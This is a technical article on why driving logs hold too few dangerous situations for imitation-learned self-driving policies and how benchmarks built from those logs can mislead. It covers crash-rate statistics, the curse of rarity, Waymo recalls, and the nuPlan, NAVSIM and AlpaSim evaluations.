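Police in the United States reported 6.18 million crashes over 3.29 trillion miles of driving in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles. But a log comes from one car, and a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so the rate for a single car has to count the vehicles in crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car crashed after 100. The National Safety Council lists NHTSA's estimate of 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024, or 3.3 per million miles.

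The table applies these rates to two logs. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, including stops, the logs cover 54,000 and 2.4 million miles.

| Crash involving the recording car | Rate per million miles | Expected in 1,800 hours | Expected in 80,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 3.3 | 0.18 | 8.0 |
| Non-fatal injury crash | 0.93 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Fatal crash | 0.017 | 0.0009 | 0.04 |

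If crashes occur independently, the smaller log has an 84 per cent chance of containing no police-reported crash, and the larger log has about a 4 per cent chance of containing a fatal one. If the average speed were 20 mph, every expected number would be a third lower. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police. NSC's estimates include them and would roughly double the expected total for the larger log, to 17.

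At ten decisions a second, an 80,000-hour log with eight crashes contains 2.9 billion decisions. If the last five seconds before each crash are the ones that matter, they account for 400 decisions, or about one in seven million. Behaviour cloning gives each of these the same weight as a decision on an empty motorway.

Some of those 400 decisions are also bad examples. If the recorded driver caused the crash by braking too late, cloning teaches the policy to do the same. A near miss in which the driver reacted well is a better demonstration. Near misses are presumably much more common than crashes, but official statistics don't include them.

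### What careful drivers avoid

These estimates are probably too high for a company's own recordings. NHTSA attributes 30 per cent of traffic deaths in 2024 to crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver and 29 per cent to speeding-related crashes, and some crashes involve both. A company whose drivers are sober and keep to the speed limit avoids recording much of this danger, although drunk and speeding drivers can still appear in the traffic around its cars.

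Good drivers also act early, for example by slowing down as they pass a stopped bus in case a child steps out from behind it. Logs therefore contain many slow, uneventful passes and hardly any emergency stops. They also don't record why the driver slowed down, since no child appeared.

Liu and Feng (*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, 2024) point out that this problem gets worse as driving improves. A safer driver has fewer dangerous moments, which leaves less data for each further improvement. The same applies to a fleet that trains on its own driving.

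### What collectors leave out

A fleet records only the places and conditions its owner sends it into. nuPlan, the public dataset behind one of the benchmarks used to test CaRL, contains 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. Waymo's current operating cities get no appreciable snow, so even its very large mileage includes little or no driving in snow.

Filtering the logs after recording can remove further dangerous situations. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, used the tracks of other cars in nuPlan as extra demonstrations. They discarded any car that went more than 50 m from the recording vehicle, and any car that wasn't visible throughout the scene, because a gap in its track could come from sensor noise or a blocked view. These rules are sensible for getting accurate tracks, but the visibility rule also excludes a car that suddenly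 emerges from behind a lorry.

Most of the cars that Sonmez and colleagues observed were doing something routine, such as keeping to their lane. To find more interesting driving, they added up how much each car's heading changed during a scene, giving a total $h_i$, and chose cars with probability proportional to $e^{h_i/\tau}$. With τ = 0.5 and headings in radians, a car that turns a right-angled corner is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one that goes almost straight. This favours turns and lane changes, but not braking hard in a straight line for a pedestrian, because the car's heading barely changes.

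### One action per situation

Suppose a driver at 60 km/h brakes for a dog and stops two metres short of it. The log contains the braking and its result, but not what would have happened if the driver had swerved. Statisticians call such an unobserved outcome a *counterfactual*.

Physics is enough to work out some counterfactuals. If the car had started braking half a second later, it would have travelled another 8 m first and hit the dog. Others depend on how people would have reacted. Whether a swerve would have ended in a collision might depend on whether an oncoming driver moved over, and the recording doesn't show what that driver would have done because it only captured them continuing undisturbed.

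Behaviour cloning doesn't use the outcomes of drivers' actions, even though the log contains them. If a driver overtakes just before a blind bend and happens to meet no oncoming traffic, the manoeuvre enters the training data as a correct action. Comparing many drivers who chose differently in nearly the same situation could show how risky the manoeuvre was, but logs contain few such comparisons for rare situations.

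Simulation is the usual substitute for recordings of dangerous situations. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulations estimate how the software would have performed, which crash records alone can't show, but the estimates depend on the simulated behaviour of everyone else.

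### Rare situations and shifted ones

Rarity and covariate shift can both leave a policy without examples, but recording more of the expert's driving can help only with rarity. Let $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ again be how often the expert and the policy reach situation s. A child may run into the road whoever is driving, so both numbers are small and roughly equal for that situation, and a larger log will eventually include it. If the policy sometimes steers the car halfway into the oncoming lane, $d_\pi(s)$ is positive for that situation but $d_E(s)$ may be zero, so another million hours of good driving might not contain an example.

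DAgger or noise injection could teach a policy to recover from every steering error without teaching it how to respond to a mattress in its lane.

The two problems can also combine. Suppose the expert passes stopped buses at 20 km/h, but a small error in speed control makes the policy pass them at 40 km/h. A child steps out 12 m ahead. With a reaction time of one second and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 7.5 m to stop from 20 km/h and about 19 m from 40 km/h, so only the expert would stop in time. The log may contain a few children stepping out in front of slow cars, but none in front of a car going at the policy's speed.

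### The curse of rarity

Even when rare events are in the data, a model may learn little from them. Liu and Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. Each training example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change the network's weights, and training averages these gradients over a batch. If one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 1,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one.

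Their theorem compares two averages. Let Y be the gradient of one example with respect to a single weight, and p the share of safety-critical examples. One average uses Y for all n examples, and the other replaces it with zero for ordinary ones. The theorem assumes that the ordinary gradients cancel out on average, so that both averages have the same expected value μ. It also assumes that $Y^2$ is as large on average for critical examples as for ordinary ones. Then

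$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{all examples})\;\ge\;\frac1p\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{critical examples only}).$$

This is because the two variances are $(m-\mu^2)/n$ and $(pm-\mu^2)/n$, where m is the average of $Y^2$, and p times the first is at least as large as the second.

Suppose every gradient is +1 or −1, the ordinary ones average to zero, the critical ones are all +1, and p is one in a million. The true average is then 0.000001. An average over all n examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes a trillion examples to reduce the error to the size of the true average. With the ordinary gradients set to zero, the error is about $0.001/\sqrt n$, and a million examples are enough. The 80,000-hour log, with its 2.9 billion decisions, falls between the two.

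Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as $-\log_{10}p$, so this means growth in proportion to 1/p. Even that requires the variance of the critical-only average to stay roughly constant as p falls. In the example, it falls along with p, while the variance over all examples stays at about 1/n, so the signal shrinks relative to the noise. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, discusses this falling signal-to-noise ratio directly, which is the safer way to state the problem.

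The theorem's two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together in behaviour cloning. Early in training, critical and ordinary gradients may well be similar in size, as Liu and Feng argue, but the ordinary ones don't cancel because the network still has to learn to stay in its lane. Later, the ordinary gradients nearly cancel, but by then they may also be much smaller than the critical ones, so they add less noise. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. Their own application, training simulated traffic to challenge a car under test, fits the theorem better than cloning does.

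Deciding which examples are critical is also difficult. In the 2022 version, Liu and Feng warn against keeping only crashes, because a learner also needs near misses to learn what prevents a crash. Not every moment before a crash is critical either, since the danger may arise only in the last few seconds.

Ordinary methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, but the ratio for safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1. Dangerous situations also vary. If a scene has ten features (such as weather, light and road type) with five possible values each, there are almost ten million combinations, and a hundred recorded near misses cover very few of them.

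Liu and Feng estimate that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. Few learners have seen a mattress on a motorway, but they know what a mattress is and that hitting one at speed is dangerous. A policy with similar general knowledge might need few or no recorded examples of such hazards. Liu and Feng consider models trained on large amounts of text and images promising for this reason, though such models can also produce false information. How much the lack of danger in a log matters therefore depends on both the log and what the policy learned before training on it.

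### How much a clean record proves

Rarity makes safety hard to measure as well as hard to learn. Suppose a car has driven n miles without a certain event, and the true rate is λ per mile. The chance of such a clean record is about $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

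If an event never occurs in n miles of recorded driving, its true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3/n per mile. If a log of 2.4 million miles contains no wrong-way driver, the true rate could still be as high as one per 800,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet an average of five wrong-way drivers a week.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to deaths. Its benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and 3 divided by that rate gives about 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure for the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as the benchmark. At 30 mph, 100 cars driving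 day and night would need more than ten years to cover it. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before cars go on sale, and that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

Waymo's cars have now driven about that far without a human driver, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. At 30 mph, that is more than 100 times the 80,000-hour log. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using crash reports that regulators require. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

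Waymo uses some judgement in setting the human benchmark. It raises the figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo makes no such allowance when it compares airbag deployments, which also show a reduction of 82 per cent, so the adjustment for unreported crashes can't explain the result.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 for human drivers, so at most about three of its crashes with a known severity were fatal. At the national rate, a car covering the same distance would be in about 4.6 fatal crashes. A driver with exactly that rate would have none about one time in 100, and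 three or fewer about one time in three. Zero fatal crashes would therefore be fairly strong evidence of fewer deaths, while three would be almost no evidence. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for Waymo's data, which cover city streets and exclude freeways.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Suppose one release drives 20 million miles before the next replaces it. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance, so a large increase would soon be noticeable. But even if the release had no fatal crashes, we could only conclude that its fatal crash rate was at most 15 per 100 million miles, about nine times the national rate for a single vehicle. Waymo therefore uses other methods to decide whether a release is ready, and uses its crash record as a check afterwards.

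### Flooded roads and closed freeways

A fleet with a low injury rate can still mishandle unusual situations. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

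Recordings of flooded roads may be scarce for several reasons. Deep water on a fast road is unusual, and sensible drivers avoid it. The remedy also means that Waymo's cars will record fewer flooded roads. Liu and Feng list reducing the occurrence of dangerous events as one way to deal with the curse of rarity, since it protects passengers without requiring the policy to learn anything.

A second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns construction zones on freeways. In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled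 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

After the update, Waymo's cars were in eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. California then barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued another recall, but was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said none of these closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

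Seven failures in one day also show how a fleet differs from a population of human drivers. If one human driver in a thousand misreads a set of cones, the other 999 still get through, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake there. A situation that is rare for any one car can therefore produce a cluster of failures. The 3/n rule doesn't account for such clusters because it assumes independent events.

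The public record doesn't show whether imitation was at fault in any of these cases. Neither filing describes how Waymo trained the software involved, and Waymo combines imitation with reinforcement learning and separate safety checks. In the water case, the car detected the hazard, so perception didn't fail completely. We don't know whether the car lacked examples of what to do next.

### Searching and reweighting the log

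Developers can make better use of the rare events they have. In *shadow mode*, an approach Liu and Feng credit to Tesla, automated driving software runs while a person drives, and its choices are compared with the person's. A large disagreement marks a moment worth examining. Liu and Feng note that the literature has no details on how well this works.

Eli Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo trained a model to predict how difficult each recorded scene would be and used it to choose training data. According to Sonmez and colleagues, an imitation planner trained on a selected 10 per cent of the data performed as well overall as one trained on all of it, had significantly fewer collisions and followed its route better. This suggests that much of a typical log is redundant, and it fits Codevilla and colleagues' finding that more ordinary driving can make a policy worse.

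The training program can also select examples as it goes. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) does this with a measure from finance, the *conditional value at risk*. If $\nu_\alpha$ is the loss that a fraction α of examples stay below, training minimises

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\mid \ell\ge\nu_\alpha\big],$$

the average loss among the worst examples. For each batch, the program calculates every loss, estimates $\nu_\alpha$ and adjusts the network using only the examples above it. With α = 0.95 and a batch of 1,000, that leaves 50. The resulting policy handled rare events better and common driving somewhat worse. A high loss doesn't always indicate danger, however. It can also come from a faulty label or from a driver who took the less usual branch at a fork.

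Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, described a more elaborate search in June 2026. This is a vendor's account of its own products, published by a Chinese trade outlet as CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026) ("Analysing the long-tail challenge"), and it gives no measured results. Mobileye considers large amounts of data necessary but expects diminishing returns from simply adding more. Its tool, Meteor, works through millions of hours of driving in several steps:

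1. It finds a failure, such as a small object on the road that the system didn't detect.
2. It proposes a cause, for instance that low objects blend into the road surface at a distance.
3. It turns this hypothesis into a search query and retrieves similar scenes from the whole collection.
4. It tests whether the system also fails in those scenes. If so, it selects some of them for training.

Meteor looks for recurring failures, such as those involving partly hidden pedestrians. Mobileye excludes "black swan" events, which almost never recur, because it sees little training value in them. That is a reasonable use of effort, but another method has to handle those events.

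Giving rare examples more weight has a statistical cost. If example i has weight $w_i$, a common measure of how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If ten of a million examples are dangerous, giving each of the ten a weight of 100,000 makes them half of the total weight, but it cuts the effective number of examples from a million to about 40. The network may then learn details of those ten scenes, such as the colour of a particular van, instead of what made them dangerous.

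Heavy weights can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a pedestrian standing at the kerb steps out one time in 1,000, and nothing in the image shows when. Weighting those cases 1,000 times as heavily makes stepping out look about as likely as staying put, and the policy may learn to brake hard for everyone on the pavement.

Searching and reweighting cannot add situations that nobody recorded. Mobileye acknowledges that even a successful search often finds few real examples, and it uses a second tool, Genario, to generate synthetic variations of them.

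## What tests on logged driving measure and miss

A driving policy's tests usually come from the same set of recordings as its training data. The simplest test compares the policy's planned path with the one the human took. More elaborate tests build a simulation from a recorded scene and let the policy drive in it. These two kinds of test can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Any test that takes its scenes from a log also has too few dangerous situations, because the log does.

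### Prediction error and successful driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 policies in CARLA, varying the amount of data, the network and the training method. The policies controlled only the steering, while the scripted expert supplied the throttle and brake. The researchers measured each policy's squared steering error on recordings of the expert, then had it attempt 25 trips in traffic.

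Among the half of the policies with the lowest steering errors, the correlation between error and success in an unfamiliar town and weather had a magnitude of only 0.39, so differences in error accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Limiting the range of errors in this way tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, three policies with squared errors of 0.0065 or 0.0066 completed 4, 36 and 56 per cent of their trips in that town.

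In the same study, two policies had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second policy's predictions on the recordings looked much like the first's, apart from a large error in one turn. A brief mistake like this barely changes an average. If a policy's steering is wrong by 0.5 for two seconds, its mean squared error over an hour of recording rises by only 0.00014.

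An average also ignores the order of errors. A policy that alternates between steering slightly left and slightly right stays in its lane, while one that always steers slightly left drifts out of it, yet both can have the same squared error. Codevilla and colleagues tried to capture this by adding up errors over several steps, but the sum predicted driving success no better. Changing the test recordings helped more, raising the correlation with success to 0.54 when they included disturbed driving and to 0.77 when they included views from side cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right. This fits the covariate-shift account, since these recordings test the policy on views that differ from the expert's usual one.

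In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison on longer CARLA routes with 82 variants of one camera-and-laser policy. Two error measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with success in 2018 now correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, which also counts collisions and other infractions. Their own measure gives more weight to errors where the policy is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the policy several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and check how much its outputs vary. This measure correlated at 0.69 with the driving score, which leaves about half of the variation in the score unexplained.

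### Planning without cameras

The nuScenes recordings, made in Boston and Singapore, became a common open-loop test for camera-based planners. The test compares a planned path with the path the human drove over the next three seconds. Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a small network that received no information about the road in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023). Its 21 input numbers gave the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. The network's average path error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner.

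The command also contained information about the path the model had to predict, because the researchers followed common practice and derived the command from where the human drove in the next three seconds. VAD had a lower collision rate (0.14 against 0.19 per cent), but the difference came to two or three of 4,819 samples. The collision check used half-metre grid squares, which were so coarse that it counted about 2 per cent of the human drivers' paths as collisions.

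*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past positions from the small network's input, used a finer grid, and measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Path error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
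| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

Blanking VAD's camera images raised its path error by only 9 cm, while halving the speed reported to it raised the error to 3.19 m. VAD therefore depended mainly on its reported speed, although the cameras did help it avoid some collisions.

A planner can score well on nuScenes by continuing the car's recent motion, because 73.9 per cent of the data is straight driving and the speed in each test frame comes from the human driver. If the human has begun slowing before a junction, a planner that continues the slowing scores well without detecting the junction. The test therefore gives good scores to planners with the copycat problem, meaning they repeat the driver's recent actions instead of responding to the road.

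Optimising for one measure can make another worse. UniAD includes an optional step that shifts its planned path away from other road users. In one version of the planner, this step lowered collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent.

### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

*NuPlan* (2021) proposes a closed-loop test based on real recordings. It gives the example of a car that is overtaking and has to decide whether to continue or pull back in. The right choice depends on how the other drivers respond, which an open-loop test can't show.

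nuPlan scores planners in both ways, which made a direct comparison possible. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenes. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores measure 15 seconds of simulated driving, with the other vehicles either replayed or reacting. All scores run from 0 to 100.

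| Planner | Method | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score and one of the worst closed-loop scores. Its only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, so it has no information about other cars. In one scene, it correctly predicted which lane the human took, but after half a second of simulation it began to extrapolate its own small errors and eventually left the road. IDM, which follows simple rules, took a different lane from the human and stayed safely in it, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop score.

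A planner's open-loop score may have little to do with how well it drives. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by letting a small network adjust the rest of PDM-Closed's plan. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the car drove exactly as before. When the network could also adjust the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

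Adding past motion to PDM-Open's inputs had the effect the copycat problem would predict. Without the centre line as an input, two seconds of history raised the model's open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score with replayed traffic from 50 to 34. With the centre line, the closed-loop score fell by only three points, so having a good alternative cue seems to have limited the drop.

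Open-loop tests are still easy to run and repeat, and they measure how well a model fits the recordings. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, not as final evidence of driving quality.

### Log replay

A closed-loop test with log replay works as follows in nuPlan:

1. The simulator loads a recorded moment, with the map and the position, speed and heading of every road user.
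2. The policy plans a path from the ego vehicle's current position.
3. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of a car works out where the ego vehicle will be a tenth of a second later.
4. The simulator moves everyone else to their recorded positions for that moment.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until 15 seconds have passed, which takes 150 plans.
6. A formula scores the drive for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

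*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduces a later benchmark based on nuPlan's recordings, gives a compact version of the formula:

$$\text{score}=C\cdot D\cdot\frac{5P+5S+2F}{12}.$$

C is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if it leaves the road and 1 otherwise. P is its progress as a share of what a good planner could safely achieve. S is 0 if the ego vehicle would soon hit someone by continuing at its current speed and heading, and F is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A smooth, safe drive with 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A car that stands still when it should move off can still score 7/12, or 58 per cent, so this formula is lenient towards the inertia problem. (nuPlan's own score adds a penalty for making no progress.)

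Log replay can produce false failures and false passes because the other road users can't react. Suppose the human's car is in the right-hand lane at 15 m/s. Car B follows 12 m behind it, and car C is further back in the left-hand lane. C slows to let the human in. After two seconds the human's car moves left, and B drives through the space it left.

In the simulation, the policy stays in the right-hand lane and brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², down to 10 m/s. B continues at its recorded 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5 m during the two seconds of braking and by 5 m every second after that, so B hits the ego vehicle 3.4 seconds after braking begins. An attentive driver in B would have slowed down too.

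Suppose the policy keeps its speed and moves left three seconds later than the human did. C still eases off as recorded, although nobody is moving over yet. It drives at 12 m/s instead of 15 m/s for four seconds, which puts it 12 m further back. If C is then 8 m behind the ego vehicle, the lane change counts as safe. But a real driver with no reason to ease off would have been 12 m further forward, overlapping the ego vehicle by 4 m, and the same lane change would have caused a crash.

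Benchmarks deal with false failures like B's by not counting certain collisions from behind. This protects cautious policies, but it also excuses a policy that brakes hard for no reason. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that its scoring therefore gives little weight to what is behind the car. This may also be why a policy with only front cameras scored about as well on that benchmark as policies with cameras all around the car. No similar rule corrects false passes, because they leave no collision to examine.

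Dauner and colleagues describe another fault of replay. If the policy drives faster than the human did, it reaches places the recording car hadn't yet observed, and objects can suddenly appear in front of it.

### Road users who react

The usual remedy is to let simulated drivers follow a rule. nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model, the same IDM that appears in the table as a planner. It sets a vehicle's acceleration to

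$$a\,(1-r^{\delta}-g^{2}),$$

where a is the maximum acceleration, r is the vehicle's speed divided by its target speed, and g is a safety margin divided by the gap to the vehicle ahead. The exponent δ controls how it eases off as it nears its target speed. A car at its target speed slows at a/4 when the gap is twice the safety margin, and at 4a when the gap is half of it. With this rule, B would have slowed down behind the ego vehicle.

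Drivers under this rule keep strictly to the centre of their lanes. Dauner and colleagues consider this unrealistically passive, but they find replayed traffic excessively aggressive because it ignores the ego vehicle. Pedestrians usually follow the log in both kinds of test.

The rule can also distort comparisons between planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the full description of the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage as a planner because the traffic around it follows similar assumptions. This can't fully explain IDM's lead over the learned planners, since it also outscored them in replayed traffic.

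Simulated drivers can instead learn from recordings, as the traffic models fine-tuned with CAT-K do. They can change lanes, hesitate and give way more like people than drivers controlled by a formula can. But such a driver is also an imitation policy, with the same weaknesses as the policy under test. If the ego vehicle drifts across the centre line, the model controlling the oncoming car will have been trained on few examples of how people respond. Learned traffic is therefore likely to be less realistic when the policy under test makes a serious mistake than when it drives normally.

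### Camera views from new positions

nuPlan's closed-loop simulator gives planners the exact positions of other road users, so it can't test a policy that drives from camera images. Newer simulators use Gaussian splatting, as RAD does, to render camera images from the policy's own position.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, checked whether rendered images mislead a policy that has trained only on real ones. They compared three conditions:

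| Images | Accuracy in recognising the scene | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, from the recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, from other positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering made the policy worse at recognising roads, pavements and vehicles, but its driving score hardly changed. The score fell sharply only when the researchers also moved the car away from its recorded position. Moving the car hardly affected recognition, so poor rendering probably wasn't the main cause of the drop. This supports covariate shift as the explanation, though the moved positions also come from four seconds later in each scene, when the traffic is different.

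The test covered sideways moves of at most 2 m, and the researchers had removed scenes with poor reconstructions. It doesn't show how well rendering works for a car that has swung halfway across a junction.

### What the test scenes leave out

Better traffic and better images don't change which situations the test contains. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers take the test scenes from a log.
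2. The log contains few dangerous situations.
3. The test therefore contains few dangerous situations.
4. Good driving in ordinary scenes is weak evidence of good driving in dangerous ones.

A high score on logged driving is weak evidence that a policy is safe in dangerous situations, because a policy that follows a shortcut can do well in ordinary traffic and fail only when the shortcut stops working. The score would be stronger evidence if policies handled danger by the same means as ordinary traffic.

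Suppose a fault shows itself in one scene in 100,000. The chance that at least one of 1,000 randomly chosen test scenes triggers it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.01 ,$$

or about 1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would take roughly 300,000 scenes. If each scene lasts 15 seconds, 100,000 of them amount to 417 hours, or 12,500 miles at 30 mph. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet such a fault about 320 times a week, although the test would almost certainly have missed it.

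Developers can choose test scenes that are harder to plan for, but these aren't necessarily more dangerous. In the full recordings behind *NAVSIM*, a car that keeps its speed and heading scores 79 per cent. *NAVSIM* removed every scene where this approach scored above 80 per cent, and the approach's average score fell to 22 per cent. The remaining scenes contain more turns and changes of speed.

They also removed scenes where the human driver's path scored below 80 per cent, to exclude labelling errors and make sure that every scene had an acceptable solution. But if the human came close enough to another road user to fail the time-to-collision check, S is 0 and the score can't exceed 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The filter therefore removes every scene where the formula detects a near miss in the human's driving, which is the kind of scene most important for testing safety.

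Training and test scenes from the same source can share misleading correlations as well as a lack of danger. Suppose every busy pedestrian crossing where a fleet records has a yellow sign. A policy might learn to slow down mostly in response to the sign rather than the pedestrians. It would then fail at a busy crossing without the sign, but held-out scenes from the same streets wouldn't reveal this, because the sign and the pedestrians still appear together in them.

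Closed-loop testing can expose a policy's reliance on the car's own recent motion, because the policy now produces that motion. But the sign and the pedestrians remain correlated, because the simulator reproduces the street as recorded.

This affects how to interpret the finding that the KE:SAI policy outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. KE:SAI took about 1,650 of its 1,800 training hours from NVIDIA's public Physical AI AV collection, and NVIDIA describes testing Alpamayo in its AlpaSim simulator on 910 scenes from the same collection. The shared source doesn't invalidate the comparison, but good results on recordings from another fleet would be stronger evidence that the policy generalises. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) includes such a test. It trains planners only on NAVSIM, then tests them in HUGSIM, a simulator with rebuilt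 camera scenes and vehicles that react.

Repeated use of a test also weakens it. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the driver-assistance system openpilot to AlpaSim, reports that its developers used one set of scenes to choose their training recipe and even the random seed. They therefore treat that set as development data and rely on a private leaderboard as the held-out test.

### Four current benchmarks

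Current benchmarks repair different parts of the problem.

| Benchmark | Other road users | Camera images | When the policy gets feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | Replayed | Recorded | Never, after one four-second plan |
| NAVSIM v2 (pseudo-simulation) | Vehicles follow IDM, pedestrians replay | Recorded, then rendered in advance | Once, from positions near the end of its first plan |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated | Computer graphics | Throughout the drive |
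| AlpaSim, 2026 challenge | Replayed | Rendered during the drive | Throughout the drive |

NAVSIM gives the policy real camera images from a single moment. The policy commits to a four-second path, and a bird's-eye-view simulation computes the outcome. The benchmark corrects the worst fault of the nuScenes tests. A network given only the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command scored 65.6 per cent, while every policy with cameras scored above 83 and the human driver scored 94.8. But NAVSIM can't test recovery, because the policy never has to plan from a position it reached through its own mistake.

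Pseudo-simulation adds such positions without running a full simulation. Before testing any policy, Cao and colleagues render images from places around the human's position four seconds later. These lie every half metre to the side, up to 2 m, and every 5 m along the road. The policy first plans from the real image, and the simulator works out where that plan would take it. The policy then plans again from each rendered position. If $\hat x$ is the endpoint of the first plan and $x_i$ a rendered position, its score $s_i$ there gets the weight

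$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1 .$$

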